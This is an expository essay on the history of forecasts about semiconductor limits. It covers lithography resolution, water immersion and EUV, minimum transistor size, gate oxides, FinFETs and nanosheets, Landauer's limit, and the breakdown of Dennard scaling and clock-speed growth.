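Engineers had three techniques for lowering k1. They distorted the pattern on the mask in advance, for example by adding small shapes at the ends of lines, so that the blurred image came out right. They lit the mask at a slant, which moves the two beams further apart in the lens. They also made masks in which the light from neighbouring openings is out of step, so that it cancels in the dark gap between them. Whether Moore was wrong therefore depends on what he meant by "conventional". Lithography with the masks and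 lighting of the early 1990s did reach its limit at about the point where he expected trouble.

Moore was right that materials would be difficult. The next wavelength, 193 nm, required an entirely new family of resists because the old ones absorbed the light. It also required lens parts made of calcium fluoride, which few companies could supply. Burggraaf puts the cost of running the first such machines at two and a half to three times that of 248 nm machines. Manufacturers took years to solve these problems, but they went on to use 193 nm light for far finer features than Moore had thought possible.

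Official expectations changed quickly in those years. The American industry's 1997 roadmap put the limit of deep ultraviolet light at the 150 nm node, in 2001. Within fourteen months, a new study had extended that limit to 70 nm. A marketing director at Canon told Burggraaf that "the death knell for optics has been sounded so many times" that it was almost impossible to tell when the end would come.

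Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998) repeated a forecast common in the late 1990s, that ultraviolet lasers and optical tricks would work down to about 0.1 micrometres and anything finer would need X-rays. Nobody had yet made a commercial chip with X-rays. The article also stated as a law of optics that the wavelength can be no larger than the smallest feature. This amounts to assuming that k1 equals the numerical aperture. But with a k1 of 0.28 and a numerical aperture of 1.35, features can be about a fifth of the wavelength.

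In a note added in 2011, the article's author took pride in the forecast because features had by then reached roughly 35 nm, within the same order of magnitude as 0.1 micrometres. That judgement is generous, because a factor of almost three in feature size is a factor of about eight in density, or three doublings, and optical machines reached roughly 35 nm without X-rays.

### Water instead of a shorter wavelength

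The industry planned to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm. The toolmaker SVGL announced a 157 nm machine in late 1998, and Intel paid for a study of the possible obstacles. The worst obstacle again concerned materials, because masks for 157 nm seemed to require calcium fluoride, which expands so much when it warms up that the pattern would shift.

At an industry workshop on 157 nm lithography in July 2002, Burn Lin, a lithography researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said the plan was unrealistic, according to The Fab's *Lithography Wars*. He proposed keeping the 193 nm light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so it shortens the light's wavelength to 193/1.44, or 134 nm, which is shorter than 157 nm in air. In the formula, the gain appears as a larger aperture, n · sin θ. This value cannot exceed 1 in air,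 where the best lenses reach about 0.93, while lenses for water reach 1.35. Lin himself had once put the limit of optical lithography at 150 nm. He had not expected apertures above 0.9, or that manufacturers would learn to polish wafers flat enough to work with a very small depth of focus.

The industry adopted water immersion and dropped 157 nm lithography. With a wavelength of 193 nm, a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a k1 of 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193/1.35, or 40 nm.

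| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | k1 | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 micrometres |
| Stepper, early 1990s | 365 nm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 micrometres |
| Deep ultraviolet, 1999 | 248 nm | 0.63 | 0.46 | 180 nm |
| Deep ultraviolet with water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |

The final figure is 36 times smaller than the limit of 1.44 micrometres that experts had calculated in the late 1970s. Shortening the wavelength from the 240 nm they had allowed for to 193 nm contributed a factor of only 1.24. The other factor of 29 came from the aperture, which grew eightfold, and k1, which fell to little more than a quarter. The experts had treated both as constants. Making lines 36 times narrower increases density about 1,300 times. That is ten doublings, which at two years each is twenty years of Moore's law.

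A forecast from early 2002 stands up better. Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* quotes an expert who thought that the 45 nm node would require extreme ultraviolet or electron projection, unless an invention significantly changed how people practised optical lithography. The industry reached that node with neither technology, but water immersion was arguably such an invention, which would make the conditional forecast correct. However, the forecast gave no indication of how likely such an invention was, and within months Lin was publicly arguing for immersion.

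Manufacturers then went below 40 nm with the same machines by exposing a layer more than once. They print every second line, etch it, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. The formula still limits how close together lines can be in each exposure, but the finished chip combines lines from more than one. Two exposures can in principle bring the half-pitch down to 20 nm. Each layer made this way needs extra processing, and the second pattern has to land between the lines of the first with an error of a few nanometres at most.

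### The long delay of EUV

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses light of 13.5 nm, fourteen times shorter than 193 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. Each mirror consists of dozens of thin layers whose faint reflections add up, and even a good one reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. The light typically reflects eleven times, including once off the mask, which leaves about 2 per cent of it. The source therefore has to be extremely bright. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and engineers needed years to make it powerful enough.

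In 1999 SVGL was developing EUV for the 70 nm node. A few years later the research consortium SEMATECH was aiming for first use in 2007, and forecasters expected EUV to be used in volume production at the 45 nm node. According to DIGITIMES, Samsung became the first to adopt EUV in 2018, eleven years after SEMATECH's target, when it used it for its 7 nm process, and memory chips followed in 2020. EUV's delay was the reason for Mack's 2015 forecast about the cost of a transistor.

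Forecasters were right that chipmakers would eventually need a much shorter wavelength. In 1991 Physics Today named roughly the right part of the spectrum, since many physicists count EUV's wavelength, 13.5 nm, as a soft X-ray. But its forecast was for the 256-megabit memory chip, and manufacturers did without such light for another 27 years. EUV also differs from the X-ray lithography that IBM paid for. Mirrors can focus light at 13.5 nm, so the mask can be four times larger than the pattern and need not be held just above the wafer.

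The delay of EUV did not stop Moore's law, because water immersion and repeated exposures let chipmakers keep shrinking features in the meantime. A forecaster in 2002 who knew that EUV would not arrive until 2018 might reasonably have concluded that features would stop shrinking for a decade.

### EUV with a larger aperture

The first EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. With a k1 of 0.3, they can print a half-pitch of 0.3 × 13.5/0.33, or about 12 nm. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, has since raised the aperture to 0.55 ("high-NA" EUV), which reduces the half-pitch to about 7 nm. Wccftech's *SK hynix becomes the first in the industry to deploy ASML High* reports that the new machine prints features 1.7 times smaller and allows 2.9 times the density. That agrees with the formula, since 0.55/0.33 is 1.67 and its square is 2.8.

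A k1 of 0.3 is demanding but realistic. In a 2026 talk on the history of lithography, Goossens put k1 at about 1 in the early days and below 0.3 for the most critical layers that manufacturers now print with deep ultraviolet light.

High-NA EUV reached volume production in 2026, on a small scale. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using the technology for certain layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors and shipping those processors to customers. Yield matched that of older EUV machines. In September ASML (2026) and Intel reported that more than a million wafers had gone through the High-NA machines, but this total includes tests and research, so it does not show how many chips have reached customers.

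Shortly before Intel's announcement, the trade site SemiWiki had argued that the technology worked but that nobody had shown it could achieve the yield, reliability and cost needed for profitable mass production. Intel's results partly address the doubts about yield and reliability. They do not show that chipmakers need the machine yet, because Intel can print the same layers on its older EUV machines. TSMC objects mainly to the cost, and one of its executives said that high-NA EUV was too expensive for the expected benefit.

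The objection seems to be about timing. TSMC now intends to use high-NA EUV in volume from 2030, according to a September 2026 announcement with ASML. Memory makers plan to start earlier. The Korea Times' *Samsung, ASML expand partnership to introduce next-gen lithography by 2028* reports that Samsung is aiming for 2028, and TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026) gives the same target for SK hynix.

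The new optics print only half as large an area from a standard 6-inch mask as the older optics, so to make a very large chip, the manufacturer has to join two exposures precisely at a seam. TSMC and ASML want to remove the seam with 12-inch masks, which they hope to have ready for production by 2033.

The formula also gives a limit for EUV. In a vacuum the aperture cannot exceed 1, and k1 cannot fall below 0.25, so a single exposure at 13.5 nm cannot print a half-pitch below 3.4 nm. A shorter wavelength or multiple exposures per layer could print smaller features. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes proposals, presented at a 2026 conference, to use shorter wavelengths of light or beams of helium atoms, which have far shorter wavelengths than light. Most of the equipment for either does not exist yet. The report compares these proposals to the many candidates that once competed to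 replace optical lithography, of which only EUV succeeded.

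## Forecasts that the transistor could not be made smaller

Finer printing only helps if the smaller transistors still switch on and off. From 1962 onwards, physicists and engineers calculated how small a transistor could be, regardless of the tool used to print it. Over four decades, the minimum size they calculated fell from 10 micrometres to about 10 nanometres. Most of the calculations were reasonable for the kind of transistor they described, and manufacturers got past the limits by changing the transistor.

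### How a MOSFET switches and what goes wrong

The standard transistor is the MOSFET, short for metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor. Two regions, the source and the drain, lie a short distance apart in the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers dope both, which means they add a small number of foreign atoms, so that they contain many free electrons. They dope the silicon in between with a different element that leaves it almost without free electrons, so no current flows. Above the gap lies the gate, an electrode on a thin insulating layer of silicon dioxide, the gate oxide. A positive voltage on the gate draws electrons to the surface below. Past a certain voltage, the threshold, they form a conducting channel from source to drain, and the switch is on. (A second type works the same way with the charges reversed, and modern chips use both.)

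The source and the drain each have a depletion layer around them, a zone without mobile charge that keeps them isolated from the rest of the silicon. Its thickness is

w = √(2εV / eN)

where V is the voltage across the layer, N the number of dopant atoms per unit of volume, e the charge of an electron and ε the permittivity of silicon, a constant of the material. If the channel is shorter than the two depletion layers together, they meet, and current flows whatever the gate does. Engineers call this punch-through.

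According to the formula, a designer can make the layers thinner by lowering the voltage or adding dopant. Lowering the voltage is hard, for reasons that also affect heat. Adding dopant to the silicon raises the electric field required to form a channel, and too strong a field destroys the oxide. A thinner oxide lets a low voltage produce the necessary field, but once the oxide is only a few nanometres thick, electrons tunnel through it. This quantum effect grows exponentially as the oxide gets thinner.

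Small transistors also vary by chance. Dopant atoms land at random, so a region that should contain n of them typically has √n too many or too few. With 10,000 atoms that is an error of 1 per cent, and with 100 atoms it is 10 per cent. As a result, transistors of the same design switch at different voltages.

### Early limits on devices and wires

In *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), Wallmark and Marcus of RCA Laboratories considered random doping, manufacturing precision, heat and cosmic rays. Assuming a computer with 100,000 components that should run for a month between failures, they calculated that the smallest workable device would be about 10 micrometres on each side. Many devices of the day were only two to five times larger, so Wallmark and Marcus concluded that shrinking alone had little future.

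Twenty years later, chip components were well below that size. In *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, the electrical engineer James Meindl gave 71 square micrometres as a representative area for a memory cell in a 256-kilobit DRAM, a chip with some 600,000 components. Each cell held a transistor and a capacitor in an area equal to a square 8.4 micrometres on a side. Wallmark and Marcus had limited their claim to circuits without redundancy, in which one failure stops the machine, and memory makers began adding spare cells at about this time. Wallmark and Marcus were also right that radiation would cause temporary errors. May found at Intel in 1977 that alpha particles caused such errors.

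Robert Keyes, a researcher at IBM, argued in IEEE Spectrum (1969) that heat would prevent logic circuits from becoming more than about ten times faster. He considered limits on size in *Physical problems of small structures in electronics* (1972) and found that the tightest was in the wires. A thin wire has a high resistance, and a dense current drags metal atoms along until the wire breaks, an effect known as electromigration. Keyes concluded that conductors could not be narrower than a few hundred ångströms, or a few tens of nanometres.

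That estimate has proved more accurate than any other from the period. On TSMC's version of the "5 nm" node, the finest metal lines repeat about every 28 nm, so each line is about 14 nm wide if lines and gaps have equal widths. Keyes was off by a factor of about two after half a century, even though manufacturers had replaced aluminium with copper, which resists electromigration better.

Wires did become the bottleneck. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a review from the mid-1990s, compares a transistor with a wire one millimetre long. At a feature size of 1 micrometre, the transistor takes ten times as long to switch as the wire takes to respond, but at 0.1 micrometres the wire takes at least ten times as long as the transistor. Designers adapted by using thick wires for long distances and thin ones for short distances. Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental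 Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that chips went from four layers of wiring to sixteen, and that in fast chips 50 to 80 per cent of all logic gates only pass signals along.

In *Physical limits in digital electronics*, Keyes (1975) returned to heat, this time as a limit on miniaturisation. By 1992 he no longer thought this limit was close. In *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Keyes (1992) noted that the chips in large computers gave off 30 watts per square centimetre, while engineers had shown that they could remove 1,000.

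### Hoeneisen and Mead's smallest transistor

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), at the California Institute of Technology, made the most careful early calculation of the MOSFET's minimum size. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, they assumed that the shortest possible channel was two depletion layers long and calculated how thin those layers could be.

Hoeneisen and Mead let the field in the oxide reach 3 million volts per centimetre, half the strength at which the oxide begins to leak noticeably. Because of tunnelling, they took 5 nm as the thinnest usable oxide. These two limits set the lowest supply voltage at 0.7 volts and the doping at 4 × 10^17 atoms per cubic centimetre. About 1 volt already exists across the junction without any supply, so the total voltage was 1.7 volts and the depletion layer was 0.074 micrometres wide. The shortest channel was twice that width, or 0.15 micrometres.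 With a 2-volt supply, which left more margin, the minimum was 0.24 micrometres. They expected these numbers to be right within a factor of two.

They then checked whether random variation in doping would rule out their smallest transistor. On a chip with a million transistors, they wanted 80 per cent certainty that no transistor had a doping error above 40 per cent. This requires an average of 170 dopant atoms in a cube half as wide as the channel is long. The standard deviation is then 13 atoms, so an error of 40 per cent, or 68 atoms, is more than five standard deviations and happens about once in five million cases. The smallest transistor had almost exactly 170 atoms in that cube, so random doping was close to being a limit too.

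The shortest channels in production were about ten times longer than the limit. Hoeneisen and Mead used Moore's chart, which still assumed one doubling a year, and expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade. Doubling slowed after 1975, so the industry did not test the limit until about 2000, when features were between 180 and 130 nm. In 1992 Keyes still called this limit "very durable", though he pointed out that designers could get around such estimates with uneven doping, and that other materials could withstand stronger fields.

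Hoeneisen and Mead also thought that a square centimetre could hold at most 10 to 100 million transistors. Apple's M1 Max has 57 billion on 4.25 square centimetres, or 13 billion per square centimetre.

They had specified that their limit applied to flat silicon transistors with a silicon dioxide insulator, "as we know them today". But they also wrote in the introduction that the number of devices per unit area "must level off", which followed only if engineers kept to that design.

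Their paper also contains a much lower figure. With the heaviest doping the oxide could tolerate and no supply voltage, the depletion layers would be 0.01 micrometres thick and the channel 0.02 micrometres, or 20 nm, long. Gates on today's leading chips are roughly 15 nm long. The 20 nm figure was only a lower bound for their design, because a transistor needs some voltage to operate, and the voltage makes the depletion layers thicker.

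### Meindl's limit of 100 nanometres

In the early 1980s, Meindl calculated minimum channel lengths between 0.4 and 0.2 micrometres, depending on the type of circuit. Leakage set the limit, because in a short transistor the drain helps to pull electrons across the channel and some current flows even when the gate is off. He had chosen conservative margins, and another group had already reported experimental transistors with channels of about 0.15 micrometres.

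By the mid-1990s Meindl's limit was 100 nm. According to the National Academies review, this assumed a gate oxide of 3 nm to avoid tunnelling, a drain voltage of at most 1.5 volts, a threshold of 0.35 volts, and uniform doping in the channel. The review also gives the limit if one assumption changes. Light doping at the surface with heavy doping below would lower it to 50 nm. A gate on each side of a thin silicon layer, "a device that we do not yet know how to manufacture", would lower it to about 25 nm. A different insulator would also allow about 25 nm, and an oxide of 1.5 to 2 nm would allow still less.

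Taken alone, the 100 nm figure was wrong within a decade, since the Computer History Museum's *1974* reports dimensions below 100 nm by 2006. The whole list was a fair preview of the next twenty-five years. According to SpaceNews, Meindl expected in 2001 that transistors would shrink for about two more decades, down to double-gate designs with channels of about 10 nm. He said the industry had "always needed clever inventions that couldn't be predicted".

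| Estimate | Smallest device or channel | Devices or features in production then |
|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | 10 micrometres | 2 to 5 times larger |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | 0.24 micrometres at 2 volts | about 10 times larger |
| Meindl, early 1980s | 0.2 micrometres | 10 times larger |
| Meindl, mid-1990s, uniform doping | 100 nm | 4 times larger |
| Meindl, mid-1990s, double gate | 25 nm | 16 times larger |
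| Meindl, 2001 | 10 nm | 13 times larger |

Features take twenty years to shrink by a factor of ten at the usual pace of one halving every six years. So most of these estimates, from 1972 to 2001, put the smallest transistor roughly twenty years away. The last estimate has held up well, because gates have come close to 10 nm without reaching it.

### The gate oxide runs out

Meindl's minimum oxide thickness of 3 nm was a judgement about how much leakage a circuit can tolerate. Tunnelling current has no sharp threshold, but grows roughly tenfold for every 0.2 nm reduction in oxide thickness. Engineers went below 3 nm because the leakage was still small compared with the other currents in the circuit.

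In 1999 the warnings became more specific. David Muller and colleagues at Bell Laboratories reported in *Nature* that they had examined oxides as thin as 1 nm with an electron microscope. The atoms next to the silicon do not insulate as well as those in the middle of the layer, so a usable oxide had to be at least 0.7 nm thick, about four silicon atoms across. Rough surfaces raised the minimum to 1.2 nm with the methods then available. In *Science* the same year, an Intel engineer described two more obstacles, for which he knew of no solutions. Above a certain concentration, dopant atoms form clusters and stop contributing charge, and transistors had become so small that the exact number and position of the dopant atoms mattered.

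The warning about silicon dioxide was correct. Intel's 2003 process had a 1.2 nm oxide, and so did its 2005 process. To gain speed without thinning the oxide, Intel stretched or squeezed the silicon crystal in the channel, which helps charge move through it. This strained silicon increased the current but did not reduce leakage.

In 2007 Intel changed the insulator. The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance per unit of area,

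C/A = κε₀ / d

where d is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ a constant of nature and κ a property of the material. For silicon dioxide κ is 3.9, and for hafnium dioxide it is about 20. A hafnium dioxide layer 3 nm thick therefore acts on the channel like 3 × 3.9/20, or about 0.6 nm, of silicon dioxide, while electrons have to tunnel through the full 3 nm. In practice a thin film of silicon dioxide remains underneath, and the whole stack is equivalent to about 1 nm.

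The gate also had to change. Manufacturers had made gates from silicon since the late 1960s, and a silicon gate has a small depletion layer, which adds a few tenths of a nanometre to the effective thickness of the insulator. That hardly mattered when the oxide was 10 nm thick, but it mattered a great deal at 1 nm. Metal gates do not have this layer.

Muller's limit still holds when measured in atoms. Meindl had listed a better insulator as a possibility, and several laboratories were already looking for one in 1999, so "no known solutions" meant that nobody had one ready for production.

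### Fins and nanosheets

A better insulator did not stop current from leaking between source and drain. That required bringing the gate closer to all of the channel, because the gate of a flat transistor controls the silicon at the surface, and current leaks through the silicon below.

A standard approximation describes how far the drain's influence extends into the channel:

λ = √( (ε_Si / ε_ox) · t · d / n )

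Here t is the thickness of the silicon that the gate must control, d is the thickness of the oxide, and n is the number of sides with a gate. The ratio of the permittivities of silicon and its oxide, ε_Si/ε_ox, is about 3. The channel should be roughly five times as long as λ. With a gate on one side, silicon 15 nm thick and an oxide of 1 nm, λ is 6.7 nm and the shortest channel is 34 nm. Meindl's transistor of 2001 had a gate on two sides, a silicon layer of 3 nm and an oxide of 1 nm. This gives a λ of 2.1 nm and a shortest channel of 10.6 nm, close to the 10 nm he gave.

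Manufacturers made the silicon thin by standing it on edge. In a FinFET, the channel is a narrow ridge, or fin, and the gate covers both sides and the top. Intel sold the first such processors in 2012. A transistor can have several fins side by side to carry more current. Markov expected fins to keep transistors shrinking for several generations, and they did. Manufacturers then turned the fins on their side. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel consists of several thin, horizontal sheets stacked vertically, and the gate wraps completely around each. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022.

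Thin channels also solved the problem of random doping, because the gate now isolates the source from the drain without dopant in the channel. Channels this small would hold very little dopant anyway. A piece of channel 15 nm long, 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, doped as in Hoeneisen and Mead's smallest transistor, would contain 0.9 dopant atoms on average, and about 40 per cent of such pieces would contain none. Designers now set the threshold voltage mainly by choosing the metal for the gate.

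| Change | First volume production | Assumption that no longer held |
|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 2003 | More current requires a thinner oxide or a shorter channel |
| Hafnium-based insulator, metal gate | 2007 | The insulator is silicon dioxide |
| Fins | 2012 | The channel is flat and needs doping |
| Stacked nanosheets | 2022 | The gate leaves one side of the channel open |

### Channels a few atoms thick

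Silicon cannot get much thinner, because below about 3 nm its surfaces are so rough compared with its thickness that they scatter electrons and reduce the current. Researchers are therefore testing materials that naturally form flat sheets. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide, for example, is three atoms (about 0.7 nm) thick and has no broken bonds at its surface.

In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, ASML and TSMC announced transistors of this kind made on a standard production line for 300 mm wafers. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that the team used molybdenum disulphide for the n-type transistors and tungsten disulphide or diselenide for the p-type. A caption from the VLSI Symposium (2026), where the team presented the work, lists the materials the other way round. The team first made tungsten contacts, then transferred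 the atom-thin film onto them, and finally added the insulator and gate.

The gates repeat every 50 nm. Luke James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that each gate is 28 nm long and that 94 per cent of the devices work.

These transistors are no smaller than silicon ones. Their spacing is about the same as the 48 nm of the "5 nm" node, and their gates are nearly twice as long as those in today's best chips. The new results are that both types work at this spacing and that the team made them with ordinary production tools. A yield of 94 per cent is high for a laboratory but far too low for a product. If failures were independent, only about one in 500 circuits of 100 such transistors would work. Early chips had better yields than this kind of calculation predicts because their defects clustered, but a processor needs billions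 of working transistors.

### The least energy a switch can use

Meindl sorted limits into five levels: fundamental, material, device, circuit and system. Fundamental limits come from laws of nature and hold for every design. Material limits apply to a particular material, such as silicon, and device limits to a particular kind of transistor. Almost all the limits above belong to the device level, although forecasters often described them as physical or fundamental. Physics did determine these limits, but only for a given design.

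The difference between the levels is easiest to see in energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. Markov notes that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

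For a transistor with a 100 nm channel, the National Academies give a switching energy of about 10,000 electronvolts, which is 560,000 times Landauer's minimum. A rough estimate for a current transistor is 120 electronvolts, almost 7,000 times the minimum. This assumes a gate 15 nm long and 150 nm wide in total, with an insulator equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide, which gives a capacitance of about 0.08 femtofarads. At 0.7 volts, the energy ½CV² is then about 1.9 × 10^−17 joules. The wires that the transistor drives add several times as much.

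No one could build a working computer at Landauer's minimum, however, because heat would flip its switches at random. In the simplest model, an energy barrier E separates on from off, and the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, E = kT ln 2, that chance is one half. Suppose a chip has 10 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second for three years, or about 10^27 times in total. To expect no more than one error, E must be at least 62 kT, or 2.6 × 10^−19 joules. Today's transistor uses only about 70 times this minimum.

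Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that keeps all its inputs could in principle use less energy than the limit. Markov reports that experimenters have built such circuits at 4 kelvin, but they do not seem to work at large scale.

### Why the estimates keep moving

Markov attributes the failed forecasts to limits being either close and avoidable or unavoidable and far away. An engineering limit applies to one technology, and calculating it leaves out improvements that nobody has made yet. Limits derived from first principles leave out nothing, but they are so loose that they are of little use for predicting the next few decades. He cites two such calculations, which would let Moore's law continue for another 150 and 600 years. At a doubling every two years, 150 years would multiply the number of transistors by 4 × 10^22. Industry experts at the time expected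 10 to 20 more years, partly for economic reasons.

He does not conclude that every obstacle can be overcome. Experts also made forecasts that were too optimistic, because they assumed solutions that never came. An early industry estimate put processor speeds at the 45 nm node at 10 GHz, but the processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

Markov's argument has an obvious exception, because no design can make a part smaller than the atoms it is made of. Some parts of a transistor have already reached that limit. The 1.2 nm oxide was about five atoms thick, and its successor is thicker only because it is made of a different material. A nanosheet is about 5 nm thick and can lose a few nanometres at most, and a sheet of molybdenum disulphide cannot be made any thinner.

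The distances along the surface are much larger. Neighbouring atoms in silicon are 0.235 nm apart, so a 15 nm gate is about 60 atoms long, and the 48 nm from one gate to the next span about 200. An M1 Max has one transistor for every 7,500 square nanometres. According to Markov, atomic spacing limits even radical designs to one device per nanometre. A chip with one device per square nanometre would be 7,500 times as dense as the M1 Max, or almost 13 doublings.

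Quantum mechanics raises this floor slightly for any switch that works by blocking electrons. Electrons tunnel easily through a barrier thinner than about ħ/√(2mE), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the mass of an electron and E is the barrier's energy height. For a barrier of kT ln 2, this thickness is 1.5 nm. If each switch filled a square of that width, fewer than 12 doublings would remain. A higher barrier could be thinner, but it would use more energy.

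Nobody knows how to build such a device, so the 12 or 13 doublings are an upper limit for a single layer of transistors, not a forecast. In present designs, the metal contacts for source and drain take up much of the space between gates. Their resistance rises as they get narrower, a problem Keyes warned about for wires in 1972.

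## The end of rising clock speeds

Manufacturers got past the forecast limits on printing and transistor size, but not the limit on clock speed. A processor's clock is an electrical signal that beats at a steady rate, and the circuits carry out one step of work on each beat. The rate roughly doubled with each generation of chips until the early 2000s and has risen little since about 2004. Keyes had named heat as the obstacle in 1969, decades too early. By the late 1990s the industry knew what would go wrong and roughly when, yet its official figures were based on rapid growth until 2007.

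### Dennard scaling

For decades, shrinking a transistor improved it in every respect. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If a manufacturer divides every length and voltage in a MOSFET by the same factor k and multiplies the doping by k, the electric field, in volts per metre, stays the same, so the transistor works as before on a smaller scale. The depletion layers around the source and drain also become k times thinner.

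The gate and the channel form a capacitor, which has to charge before the transistor switches. Its area falls by k² and its insulator becomes k times thinner, so its capacitance C falls by k. The current I also falls by k. The switching delay is the charge divided by the current:

delay = C · V / I, which changes by (1/k · 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k

The clock can therefore run k times as fast. The power of each transistor, V · I, falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power per unit of area does not change. In a typical generation, lengths shrink by 30 per cent, so k is about 1.4. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter.

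Now suppose the voltage stays fixed. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

where f is the clock frequency. If the capacitance falls by k and the clock still speeds up by k, the power per transistor does not change. But there are k² times as many transistors per unit of area, so the power per area rises by k². At k = 1.4 it doubles every generation.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, fixed clock |
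|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per area at k = 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that the cooling has to remove that heat as fast as the power supply delivers energy, or the temperature keeps rising.

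### Clocks that outran the rule

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, acknowledges that chipmakers never followed Dennard's rule completely. In the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry set out what it would need in each of the next fifteen years. The roadmap's *System Drivers* (2005) reports that each generation had lowered the supply voltage to 0.85 of its previous value, instead of the 0.7 the rule called for, and had doubled the clock frequency instead of raising it by a factor of 1.4.

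Each generation fitted twice as many transistors into the same area, each with 1/1.4 of the capacitance, so capacitance per area rose by a factor of 1.4. Multiplying this by 0.85² for the change in voltage and 2 for the change in clock speed gives 2.0, so heat per square centimetre was doubling every generation while Dennard scaling was supposedly keeping it constant. The industry could tolerate this for a while because early chips produced little heat.

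Faster transistors raised clock speeds by a factor of 1.4 per generation, only half of the total growth. The other half came from dividing the processor's work into shorter stages. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, a series of stages like those on an assembly line, and each instruction moves forward one stage per clock cycle. The cycle must be long enough for signals to pass through all the logic gates in a stage, so stages with fewer gates allow a faster clock.

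The ITRS measures the length of a stage in gate delays, the time a standard gate takes to switch. A stage took 32 gate delays at the 180 nm node and about 25 at 130 nm, and the 2005 edition set 12 as the practical minimum. Going from 32 to 12 speeds up the clock 2.7-fold, equal to about three generations of growth at 1.4-fold each. Shortening stages further gains little, because the storage elements between them take up two or three gate delays regardless of stage length. Cutting a stage from 12 gate delays to 6 would leave three or four for useful work instead of nine or ten, so the clock would run twice as fast but each cycle would do little more than a third as much work. Shorter stages were therefore a limited source of growth, like the better packing of components, which Moore in 1975 no longer counted on for further gains.

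### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chipmakers could have kept the heat under control by lowering the supply voltage faster, but the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, made this difficult. The current through a transistor that is on depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.35 volts and the supply drops from 1.1 volts to 0.8, that margin shrinks from 0.75 volts to 0.45, and the transistor becomes much slower. To keep the speed, the designer has to lower the threshold too.

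But a transistor with a low threshold does not turn off properly. When it is off, an energy barrier holds back the electrons in the source. Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross. Their share falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so the leakage current is proportional to

10^(−V_th / S), where S is at least (kT/e) · ln 10

Here V_th is the threshold voltage, e the charge of an electron and k Boltzmann's constant (not the scaling factor). At room temperature kT/e is 26 millivolts, which makes S about 60 millivolts. Lowering the threshold of an ideal transistor by 60 millivolts therefore raises its leakage about tenfold. Many real transistors need nearer 100 millivolts for the same change, so they take a larger voltage swing to turn off. Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 volts, as Dennard's rule requires in one generation, multiplies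 leakage by 46 in an ideal transistor and by ten in a 100-millivolt one.

Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale, and were particularly concerned about memory cells, which lose their stored charge through leakage. For the next two decades, thresholds were high enough for processor designers to ignore the leakage. In 2007, Mark Bohr of Intel reported in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that it had risen at least a thousandfold, from less than 10^−10 amperes per micrometre of transistor width to more than 10^−7.

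As a rough example, suppose a chip has 300 million transistors with an average width of a third of a micrometre, or 100 metres in total. If all of them are off and leak 10^−7 amperes per micrometre, the chip draws 10 amperes, or 11 watts at 1.1 volts, while doing nothing. Another tenfold increase in leakage would raise that to 110 watts, about as much as a whole desktop processor was then allowed to use.

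The hafnium-based insulator stopped tunnelling through the gate oxide but could not remove this other leakage. Fins and nanosheets bring S closer to 60 millivolts but not below it. This limit depends only on the temperature and two constants of nature, so smaller features and better materials do not change it. Cooling the chip to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen would reduce S to 15 millivolts, but few buyers would accept the cost. The limit applies to switches that work by raising and lowering a barrier. Researchers have built transistors that switch by tunnelling and can get below 60 millivolts, but nobody sells processors made from them.

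Dennard himself soon worked with a different assumption, that the supply voltage would stay constant. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, used it to recalculate the benefits of shrinking for chips limited by leakage. They also looked for ways to run at lower voltages, where random differences between transistors become a serious problem. A threshold voltage that is 50 millivolts too high matters little when the supply is 1.1 volts, but at 0.4 volts it can take away much of the margin.

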